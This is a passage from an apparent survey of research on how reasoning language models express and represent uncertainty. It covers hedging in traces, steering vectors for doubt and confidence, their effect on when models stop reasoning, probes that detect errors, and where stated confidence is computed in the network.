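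Decisiveness also varied little with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B averaged a decisiveness of 0.68 on HLE's expert-level questions, where it got 6% right, and 0.67 on LegalBench's legal questions, where it got 76% right.

Some of the hedging in traces seems to be a style that models pick up in training. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.96 to 0.58 in Qwen2.5-7B, while RCC confidence rose slightly in both. They conclude that the fine-tuned models sound more cautious without being less confident internally. Both confidence estimates support this for Llama, but in Qwen, DeepConf confidence also fell, from 0.91 to 0.82, though by much less than decisiveness did. Prompts that asked reasoning models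 to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference to how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

A model might still use hedges consistently, even if its "perhaps" signals a different level of confidence than a human reader would assume. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models' answers to 11 sets of questions, but not on reasoning traces. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of resampled responses that did not contradict it. A phrase's value is the average confidence of all sentences containing it, so if "perhaps" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7.

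Within one set of questions, a phrase's value predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases had a correlation of 0.88 between question sets, but only 0.27 when Liu and Cohan removed "no hedge", which they had counted as a phrase. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39, though for Qwen3-1.7B it did not drop. In most of these models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains, so a steering vector that turned "probably" into "perhaps" might make no meaningful difference.

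Other studies compare hedges directly with correctness. The most favourable result comes from *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), which tested seven reasoning models on three sets of mostly multiple-choice problems. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96% of those led to a correct answer, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. The share of hedge-free traces ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study had access only to summaries of the traces for these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the summaries leave out some of the hedging.

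For the remaining traces, Pandey and colleagues also counted checking phrases such as "let me check". Their score is

hedges ÷ (checking phrases + 1)

A trace with three hedges scores 1 if it also has two checks and 3 if it has none. The score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, the same as stated confidence and higher than trace length (0.70). Some of that separation comes from the checks, so the score does not measure hedging alone.

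Studies of different words or different parts of the output found less favourable results. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at answers and found a hedge in 24.7% of wrong ones and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56. Braun and colleagues counted distinct doubt words in traces and got an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.63, depending on the model. Among traces of similar length, the range fell to 0.52 to 0.59, which suggests that hedges predict errors partly because they indicate a long trace. This does not contradict Pandey and colleagues, because the list Braun and colleagues used contains words like "ambiguous" and "dubious", which are rarer than "maybe".

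*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controls for length in a regression. On puzzles that ask for the rule behind a set of coloured grids, wrong attempts had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second task the difference was not statistically significant.

Some words that sound doubtful may not reflect doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace after which the model no longer changes its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent doubtful-sounding sentence openings both before and after that point. Counting such words in a steering experiment could therefore suggest an increase in doubt even when the model had already settled on its answer.

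### A vector from passages of stated uncertainty

Venhoff and colleagues took their uncertainty vector from traces written by three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models attempted 500 reasoning tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ten categories, such as probability, verbal logic and spatial reasoning. GPT-4o then split each trace into passages and labeled each passage by what the model was doing: stating its own uncertainty, restating the task, deducing, recalling facts, testing examples or backtracking (changing approach).

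The uncertainty label only partly overlaps with hedging. In a labelled riddle printed in the paper, "That might be a stretch, though" counts as uncertainty, but a sentence beginning "Maybe it's a city" counts as testing an example, and one beginning "Wait, perhaps" counts as backtracking. In another trace, GPT-4o gave the uncertainty label to "Hmm, let's see", which does not express doubt about any particular claim. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling produced some false positives and false negatives.

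They then averaged the activations over the uncertainty passages and subtracted the average over the full dataset:

u = mean(h in uncertainty passages) − mean(h in all traces)

The second average includes the uncertainty passages, but this only makes the resulting vector slightly shorter. If those passages make up a fraction f of the text, the overall average is f times their mean plus (1 − f) times the mean of everything else. Subtracting it from the uncertainty mean gives (1 − f) times the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Venhoff and colleagues then rescaled the vector to the length of the mean activation at that layer, which removes the difference in length.

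The lack of matched examples is a bigger problem. Passages of doubt may also be more conversational than the rest of the trace, or may tend to come just before a calculation, and the vector will include any such differences.

To choose a layer, the researchers estimated how much the next-token probabilities would change if they added the vector just before an uncertainty passage. Rerunning the model for every passage and every layer would take a lot of computation, so they used a linear approximation called attribution patching:

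estimated effect ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the change in the next-token distribution, and the gradient ∂L/∂h gives its sensitivity to each entry of the activation. They averaged the absolute size of the vector's effect over all the passages and picked layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because they used the absolute size, this method finds the layer where the vector changes the output most, whether or not the change is towards doubt.

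Finally, they steered the models on 50 tasks not used to build the vector and had GPT-4o label the new traces. Adding the vector increased the share of the trace labelled as uncertainty, and subtracting it reduced that share. The paper plots these changes but does not give the numerical values.

The share of tokens that express uncertainty can rise without any additional doubt, because it also depends on the length of the trace. If 40 of 400 tokens express uncertainty, and steering cuts the trace to 200 tokens but leaves those 40 in place, the share rises from 10% to 20%. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o's labels both defined the vector and measured its success, so a vector that mainly produced phrases like "Hmm, let's see" would score well.

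Venhoff and colleagues did not measure accuracy, stated confidence or calibration, and their limit of 1,000 tokens per response would have cut off many traces before the final answer. They report no comparison with random directions. The experiment supports the claim that a vector can raise or lower how much uncertainty these models express, but it does not show whether steering made them less confident in their answers.

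The vector had a moderately positive cosine similarity with the vector for backtracking, so adding it could make the model abandon an approach as well as express doubt about it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) inspected examples and found that steering with a direction taken from stated confidence had a similar effect on wording, making proposed answers in the trace sound surer or more doubtful.

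### Directions built from words of doubt

U-Space, the method of Braun and colleagues, needs no labelled traces. It starts from two published word lists, one with 61 markers of uncertainty and the other with 348 words that people associate with certainty. A small language model that compares meanings sorts both lists into four categories:

| Category | Some of its doubt words | Some of its certainty words |
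|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | unclear, puzzling, ambiguous | doubtless, clarifying |
| Incompleteness | unknown, unexplained, undetermined | complete, determined |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconclusive | conclusive, substantiated |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, debatable | unequivocally, decisively |

The next step is to find a direction in the model's middle layers for each word. Finding one at the final layer is easy, because the model scores each token by comparing its final activation with that token's vector, which is a row of the unembedding matrix W. But the later layers transform the activations they receive, so a direction that favours "unclear" at the final layer may have a different effect at layer 40.

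Braun and colleagues correct for this with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer changes the activation at the final layer. The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so they average it over many ordinary texts and token positions. With J as the average for layer ℓ, and e as a vector that picks out the word a, the word's direction is

g = (W diag(γ) J)ᵀ e

where γ is a set of scaling factors that the model applies just before the unembedding. To a linear approximation, moving along g is the quickest way to raise the final score of that word.

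A two-dimensional example shows what the Jacobian does. Suppose the model scores "unclear" by the first coordinate of its final activation, so the word's direction there is (1, 0). Suppose also that, on average, the later layers compute that coordinate as half the earlier layer's first coordinate plus its second coordinate. Then the direction that most raises the score of "unclear" at the earlier layer is (0.5, 1). A step along (1, 0) at that layer would raise the score less than half as much as a step of the same length along (0.5, 1).

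For each category c, the researchers average the directions of the doubt words, average those of the certainty words, and subtract:

b = norm(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and norm scales a vector to length one. They also scale each word's direction and both averages to length one, so that no word dominates. Lastly, they adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to each other. With B as the matrix whose columns are the four b vectors, the final directions are the columns of

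U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

To check that the word lists had not simply imposed the categories, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts per category. For example, one prompt might leave unclear which of two vans someone had loaded, while the other named the van. They averaged the differences in Qwen3.5's activations within each category and looked up which words the average difference favoured. These included "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "cannot" for incompleteness and "controversial" for conflicting evidence, although the prompts did not contain such words. The best match was 1.5 to 2 times as close as the best match for random directions.

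### Reading errors and inducing doubt

The evidence that these directions help predict errors is much stronger than the evidence about steering. To score a trace, Braun and colleagues measure how far the activation at the end of the reasoning points towards the four kinds of doubt, then multiply this by the trace's average token entropy. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.686 for trace length alone. The gap is small, but among traces of similar length the combined score's AUROC dropped by only about 0.02, while that of trace length fell almost to chance.

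About 77% of Gemma 4's traces contained none of the listed doubt words, and the score worked as well on those traces as on the full set. The activations evidently contain some information about likely errors even when the words in the trace do not show it.

For steering, the researchers add one of the four directions at a time:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so a λ of 0.08 adds a vector 8% as long. The intervention repeats this at 23 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5. If later layers removed none of the added vectors, their total would be close to twice the length of a typical activation.

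In one set of examples, they switched off the model's thinking mode and added a direction while it read the question. The model then gave hesitant answers to simple questions that it would normally answer directly. This setting has no reasoning trace, so the result concerns doubt in the answer. In another example, they left thinking on and added the ambiguity direction to a 50-token window inside the trace. The text before the window was identical with and without steering, and the text inside it became less confident.

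The paper presents all of this as individual examples from Qwen3.5 with a fixed random seed. Its appendix shows the effect of increasing λ for each category, with top values between 0.09 and 0.17, but does not report how often steering worked over a set of questions. It also does not report the steered model's accuracy or calibration, or compare the results with steering along random directions. The examples are reasonable evidence that the directions can influence what the model writes. But making a model hesitate over an easy question it would have answered correctly makes its expressed uncertainty less accurate.

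Reading the directions distinguishes right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.711, but adding them may not improve the model's hedging, because steering adds the same fraction of the activation's length in both cases. Strong steering could even remove the distinction, since the score depends on the proportions between the four kinds of doubt, and a large enough push along one direction would make those proportions nearly the same in every trace.

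### Testing whether the added doubt is warranted

A better test would compare the steered doubt with errors. For a signal that is either present or absent, such as whether a trace contains a statement of doubt about its answer,

AUROC = 0.5 + (w − r)/2

where w is the share of wrong answers with the signal and r is the share of right answers with it. Suppose that, before steering, 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones come with such a statement. The AUROC is 0.65. If steering raises the shares to 80% and 50%, the traces contain far more doubt but the AUROC is still 0.65. If it raises them to 80% and 30%, the AUROC is 0.75, and the extra doubt has gone mostly to the answers that deserved it.

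The researchers would also have to report accuracy, because steering the trace toward doubt can make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the Kelsham example, suppose 1874 is correct and steering makes the model both hedge and switch to 1871. The AUROC improves because the hedge now accompanies a wrong answer, but the user is worse off. Scoring the steered hedges against the model's unsteered answers would expose this.

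Measuring internal uncertainty needs similar care, because steering towards words of doubt changes the token probabilities, and an estimate based on them may change too. It would be safer to estimate uncertainty from the unsteered model, for instance by sampling new continuations at each step as Gani and colleagues did, and then check whether steering adds doubt mainly at the steps where those continuations disagree. Their three estimates often disagreed about the same trace, so a result that held for only one of them would not be very convincing.

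It also matters whether the added doubt leads the model to check its work. A steered trace with more hedges but no additional checks would score higher on the ratio used by Pandey and colleagues, whether or not its answer was right. Counting the errors the model then corrects and the right answers it abandons would show whether the doubt helped.

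## The confidence direction and the decision to stop reasoning

Steering a reasoning model towards higher confidence makes it more likely to stop once it has proposed an answer, and steering it towards lower confidence makes it more likely to keep checking. Cheng and colleagues showed this in three open models, using an activation direction derived from stated confidence. Steering towards higher confidence made the models more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, found a similar effect using text instead of activations. Models without reasoning training reconsidered when someone inserted a low confidence figure into their working, but the confidence figures they wrote themselves hardly dropped when they made a mistake.

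### Asking for confidence at every proposed answer

Reasoning models often reach the same answer several times before they stop. In the Kelsham trace, the model might write "So the bridge opened in 1874", then "Wait, that could be the station", and arrive at 1874 again a few lines later. Cheng and colleagues call the first of these sentences an answer proposal, because it gives an answer and the model could plausibly stop there.

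They used a language model to find the proposals in about 9,400 traces from Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). For each model, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer 6 to 10 times per trace on average. So most of the rechecking confirmed an answer the model already had.

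The next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" 52% to 62% of the time after a proposal in the middle of a trace, but at most 2% of the time after the last proposal. The probability of a backtracking word is therefore a quick measure of whether the model is about to continue reasoning, though some of these words introduce a check that the model does not need.

At each proposal, the researchers appended the start of a sentence giving the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.3, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.2, its stated confidence is 7.9. Stated confidence was only weakly related to stopping. Its rank correlation with whether a proposal was the last was 0.15, where the highest possible value was 0.59 because so few proposals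 are the last.

The confidence direction is the difference in mean activations between 100 high-confidence proposals and 100 low-confidence ones, split at the median. It depends only on the confidence figure the model gives, unlike the uncertainty vector that Venhoff and colleagues built from passages that sounded doubtful. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a stopping direction by subtracting the mean activation at mid-trace proposals from the mean at final ones.

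### Two directions that both affect backtracking

The researchers added or subtracted each direction at a single token, with a vector as long as the average activation at that layer. On 500 proposals held out from the fitting, they measured backtracking at the end of the proposal and the stated confidence at the end of the confidence sentence. The table shows the average change in each measure.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability, subtracted / added | Stated confidence (0–9), subtracted / added |
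|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Stopping | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | Stopping | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill | Stopping | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The two directions change backtracking by about the same amount, but only the confidence direction has much effect on stated confidence. This difference in effect on stated confidence looks smaller when the vectors are added because many proposals already have a confidence near 9 and cannot go much higher. Among proposals that started with low confidence, the confidence direction had a far stronger effect than the other direction, whether the vectors were added or subtracted.

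Each row combines results from the version of a direction that worked best for each of the two measurements, and these versions often come from different question sets and layers. For example, Olmo's backtracking figures use a confidence direction fitted on AIME, while its confidence figures use one fitted on GPQA Diamond. The claim that one direction affects both backtracking and confidence therefore depends on these versions being similar. Versions fitted on different question sets are fairly similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

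The confidence and stopping directions are nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the confidence direction's best site. Two such directions can still have the same effect, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents how sure the model is of its answer, and the second represents whether the trace has reached a point where it would normally end. The probability of backtracking falls when either coordinate rises, while stated confidence depends only on the first. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero, yet moving along either one changes the probability of backtracking. Moving along (1, 0) also changes stated confidence.

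The words that each direction favours are consistent with this. In Olmo, the low end of the confidence direction favours "questionable" and "uncertain", and the high end favours "flawless". One end of the stopping direction favours the sentence openings "However" and "But", and the other favours the start of the marker that closes the trace. The confidence direction works best in the middle layers, whereas the stopping direction stays effective almost to the last layer. Confidence may feed into a decision that the later layers carry out, but the experiment does not test this. The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from different token positions and could differ for reasons unrelated to confidence.

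Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Confidence tends to rise through a trace, so the direction might only separate late proposals from early ones. When Cheng and colleagues matched the two groups by position, removing 83% of the difference, the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. They also built a direction from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word. It changed backtracking more than either of the other directions but barely changed stated confidence, so the confidence direction does not just encode which word comes next. They do not report a test with random directions. The stopping direction is a partial substitute for stated confidence, since it shows that a vector of similar length does not necessarily change it, but there is no equivalent control for backtracking.

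### Confident sentences against confident activations

If steering along the confidence direction changes when a model stops reasoning, more confident wording in the trace might too. Cheng and colleagues tested this on mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They either replaced the proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 1874", or added that sentence after it. The control sentence was the neutral "So the answer is 1874". They compared these edits with steering at the last token of the original proposal.

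Without any change, the model ended its trace within the next 128 tokens in 3% to 11% of continuations. The table shows how many percentage points each change added.

| Change | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Append a neutral sentence | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Append a confident sentence | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Steer towards confidence, full strength | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

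Appending a confident sentence ended the most traces, but the neutral sentence accounts for 39% to 67% of that effect. Models often state an answer twice in a row just before they stop, so a second statement of any kind probably suggests that the trace is ending. The confident wording itself added 9 to 20 points, slightly less than steering did in each model.

Steering had a much larger effect on the next word. It cut the probability of backtracking by 48 to 71 percentage points, compared with 3 to 31 for the appended confident sentence. Since the researchers steered at only one token, the model could skip the immediate "Wait" and still start another check a sentence later.

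For the opposite test, Cheng and colleagues made final proposals sound doubtful, for instance with "Perhaps the answer is 1874". Without intervention, Qwen3 ended its trace within 256 tokens in about 98% of these cases. Replacing the proposal with a hedged sentence lowered this rate by 15.8 percentage points, appending the hedge by 4.6, and steering away from confidence at full strength by 27.8. Cheng and colleagues report that full-strength steering also lowered the rate more than either edit in the other two models.

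Steering that made a proposal sound more or less certain could also change whether the model stopped reasoning. In one AIME trace, Olmo had proposed 107 and then written that the answer might be smaller. With steering, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, and then ended its reasoning. Subtracting the confidence direction sometimes made a model abandon its proposal and start checking.

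### Steering the rest of the trace

Steering at a single token shows what the direction can influence but not whether the change lasts, so Cheng and colleagues also steered every new token as the models continued from a proposal. From mid-trace proposals, adding the confidence direction shortened the remaining output by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer further proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the output by 2,511 tokens and led to almost five more proposals.

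Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points with positive steering and 1.2 with negative steering. But the researchers picked each model's steering strength from the same set of runs, looking for strengths that left accuracy nearly unchanged. At other strengths, Qwen3's accuracy fell sharply, by 41 points when they subtracted the direction at a strength of 0.5 and by 14 when they added it at 0.75.

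Stopping sooner also does little harm on average partly because most traces contain only one answer, so the outcome can't change. As a harder test, Cheng and colleagues took questions on which the model reached a right answer in some traces and a wrong one in others, and counted how often it ended with the answer it had just proposed.

| Model | Right proposals kept, unsteered → steered | Wrong proposals kept, unsteered → steered |
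|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 93% → 96% | 80% → 87% |
| Qwen3 | 88% → 88% | 77% → 76% |
| R1-Distill | 91% → 94% | 72% → 80% |

Positive steering made Olmo and the distilled model keep more of their right answers and more of their wrong ones. This looks like a shift in the threshold for settling on an answer, since none of the three models became noticeably better at choosing which answers to keep. If a kept right answer counts as a hit and a kept wrong answer as a false alarm, then under steering d′ stayed at 0.62 in Olmo, went from 0.44 to 0.45 in Qwen3, and fell from 0.77 to 0.68 in the distilled model.

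These counts are the closest the paper comes to testing calibration. It does not report ECE, a Brier score or AUROC for the steered confidence figures, so it cannot show whether steering made them more accurate. Olmo's results are not encouraging, because steering in either direction narrowed the gap between its most and least confident proposals. Adding the direction raised confidence by 2.5 points in the third of proposals where it had been lowest and by 0.4 in the third where it had been highest. Subtracting it lowered confidence by 2.7 and 4.1 points respectively.

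### Steering from the first token

In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered from the first token of the trace, at a low strength of 0.1, and compared this with starting after the model had written 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Trace length, from the start / after 5,000 tokens | Average accuracy, from the start / after 5,000 tokens |
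|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% / −7.1% | −2.3 / −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% / −3.0% | −0.4 / +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill | −20.0% / −10.4% | −1.2 / −0.7 points |

Across the five benchmarks, accuracy fell most for Olmo on AIME, from 80.8% to 75.8%. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each four times, so the drop amounts to six traces. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The strongest evidence of harm on a single benchmark is the distilled model's loss on OMEGA-500, which has an interval of 2.1 to 7.8 points.

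Delaying steering until 5,000 tokens recovered about three quarters of the accuracy loss, averaged over the three models, but gave up half or more of the saving in length. Some of the recovery is trivial, because traces that end before 5,000 tokens are never steered, and most GSM8K traces are that short. The delay also did not always help. On AIME, the distilled model scored 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with steering from the start and 58.3% with delayed steering, though on only 120 traces.

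Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence does harm because the first steps shape all the later ones, and the model may skip a correction it needs. *The Shape of Overthinking*, which examined 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B, fits this explanation. Isolated backtracking early in a trace was often part of correct reasoning, while traces with wrong answers more often had clusters of backtracking near the end. But a late cluster may just mean that the problem is too hard, and then stopping sooner would save tokens without making the answer right.

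A probe can shorten traces more selectively, because the system can stop only when the current answer looks correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that hidden states contain well-calibrated information about whether an intermediate answer is correct, and used it to decide when to stop. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping as soon as a probe was 95% confident of the answer saved 68% of the tokens on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. These savings are not directly comparable with those from steering, because the experiments used different models and questions.

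### Whether models use the direction on their own

A model stops reasoning sooner when an experimenter moves its activations along the confidence direction, but this does not show that unsteered models use that direction to decide when to stop. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is a serious concern because the single-token test adds a vector as long as the activation itself, which may produce states that never occur naturally.

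To see whether the models use the direction without steering, they projected the unsteered activation at each proposal onto it. The rank correlation between this projection and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence on the same proposals. The gap was wider in traces with wrong answers, where stated confidence was almost unrelated to stopping (0.09 and −0.03) but the projection still correlated with it (0.36 and 0.58). In these two models, the activations contain information about the decision to stop that stated confidence does not.

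In the distilled model, steering along the direction worked well, but the correlation between projection and stopping was zero. The projection correlated instead with the probability of a backtracking word, at −0.46. Olmo and Qwen3 have had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the distilled model has not, so this training may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. The three models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Measuring one model at several stages of training would be a better test.

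High confidence may be enough to end a trace, but traces also end for other reasons. In some, the model writes that it has already spent a long time on the problem and settles for its current answer.

Better evidence that models naturally use their confidence comes from a simpler setting. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions with an option to decline. Confidence from the first round predicted which questions a model declined in the second. Because the first round had no option to decline, that option could not have influenced the confidence measurement. But these models answered without a reasoning trace, so the result does not establish how a model decides to stop reasoning.

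### Inserting false confidence figures

Theron edited the text to test how models respond to doubt. Four instruction-tuned models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they wrote two percentages, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in all the working so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each trace without seeing the percentages. In a check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

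The models' own confidence figures were nearly useless for finding errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the working so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the others. Among steps at the same position in a trace, confidence separated sound from faulty working with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. Guessing that later steps are more likely to be wrong did better, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

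Theron then cut traces off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 10%, 50% or 95%, and let the model continue. The 95% version is the control, since it has the same format. Making the same replacement after a correct step shows how much damage unwarranted doubt does.

| Model | Right final answer after a wrong step, 95% → 10% | Right final answer after a correct step, 95% → 10% |
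|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

All four models recovered from more errors when the confidence figure was low, but they also lost some answers they would otherwise have got right. Both effects generally grew when the prompt told the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence in the working was below 50%. With that instruction, Phi-4 recovered from 38.5% of its errors, but Llama's success rate after correct steps fell to 53.4%, compared with 76.2% when the figure was 95%. Phi-4's results come from only 25 problems, because it solved most of the others too reliably for them to be useful.

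Inserting doubt improves overall accuracy only if enough of the doubted steps are wrong. In Llama, without the extra instruction, a low confidence figure raises accuracy by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowers it by 13.0 after a correct one. Accuracy would therefore rise only if more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the steps flagged for doubt were wrong. The threshold would be 67% for Mistral and 36% for Qwen.

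### Responding to doubt without noticing errors

Reacting to a low confidence figure is much easier for a model than producing one at the right moment. The model has to detect a mistake before it can lower its confidence in response, whereas reacting to "10%" only requires continuing text that already signals doubt about the reasoning, and a correction is a natural continuation.

The backtracking rates support this explanation, because both models responded to the low figure almost regardless of whether the step before it was correct. When instructed to re-examine, Llama used backtracking words in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a correct one. Phi-4's rate was 83.5% in both cases.

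It is less clear why the models miss the errors in the first place. Theron offers three explanations. A model may be inclined to carry on as if the step it has just written were right. It may be unable to check the mathematics at all. Or it may detect the error internally but fail to express it in the percentage. The obvious way to separate the first two is to show the model its own working in a fresh prompt and ask whether it is right, but the experiment did not include this test.

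Other experiments give some support to the third explanation. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong value in an earlier step of arithmetic problems. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, including in Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. When asked for their confidence, the models gave one of two values, and their answers were wrong about as often with either value. But the probes were close to chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, so the internal signal was not an estimate of the model's chance of success either.

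Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors the models made themselves. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 even on wrong traces. Wrong traces also had higher probe scores than right traces for the same problem. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, but it may have been detecting hard problems rather than errors. On problems that this model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, wrong traces did not score higher than right ones, though only 14 problems qualified for that check.

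To build their confidence direction, Cheng and colleagues sorted proposals by stated confidence, so any error stated with high confidence went into the high-confidence group. Sorting by correctness would avoid that, but it may not produce a useful direction for steering. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted their probe's error direction from the activations of two non-reasoning models during generation, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no consistent gain as steering strength increased.

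## Where a stated confidence figure comes from in the network

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that a model assesses its answer right after writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a confidence figure. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small group of components that raise this figure, largely regardless of whether the answer is right.

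Almost all of these experiments used short answers from models that wrote no reasoning trace. They explain how a model turns a finished answer into a confidence figure, but provide little evidence about how confidence develops over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### An assessment stored just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on factual questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt contained a question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence grades without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the next token gave the grade.

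The model might work out its confidence at that final colon by going back over the question and answer, or it might already have done so at the line break. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. The request for a confidence grade comes after the line break, so any confidence signal at the line break must come from an assessment the model makes without being asked.

Steering gave the first evidence of such a signal. The researchers took 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all correct, and subtracted the average activation of the low-confidence group from that of the high-confidence group. Adding the resulting direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no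 effect. The added vectors were 6% or 15% as long as the activation, much shorter than the full-length vectors that Cheng and colleagues used at a single token, so they are less likely to have produced unnatural states.

In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This hid the answer from the model, and its confidence dropped to the lowest grade. They then restored the original activation at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, but that result is less informative because the model's output is computed directly from that token.

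Noising tests whether the stored signal is necessary. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the line break's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, again most strongly around layer 25.

The swapping experiment suggests that the activation at the line break probably carries information about confidence, and not only the content of an answer that later layers then assess. For example, if the model had low confidence in "1874" for the Kelsham bridge, the researchers would replace the activation at the line break with one from an unrelated question that the model had answered confidently, leaving the text unchanged. Such swaps raised the stated confidence, and swaps in the other direction lowered it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between two questions with similar confidence, which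 control for the disruption that any activation from another question causes.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked the final colon's attention to the question and answer, the digit changed about 10% of the time, no more than in the control condition. When they blocked its attention to the line break, the digit changed about 21% of the time. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

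With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the signal could travel through the many tokens in between. A different test on that prompt better shows how much the line break matters. The grade changed 50% of the time when no later token could draw on the last token of the answer, and 20% of the time when only the line break could.

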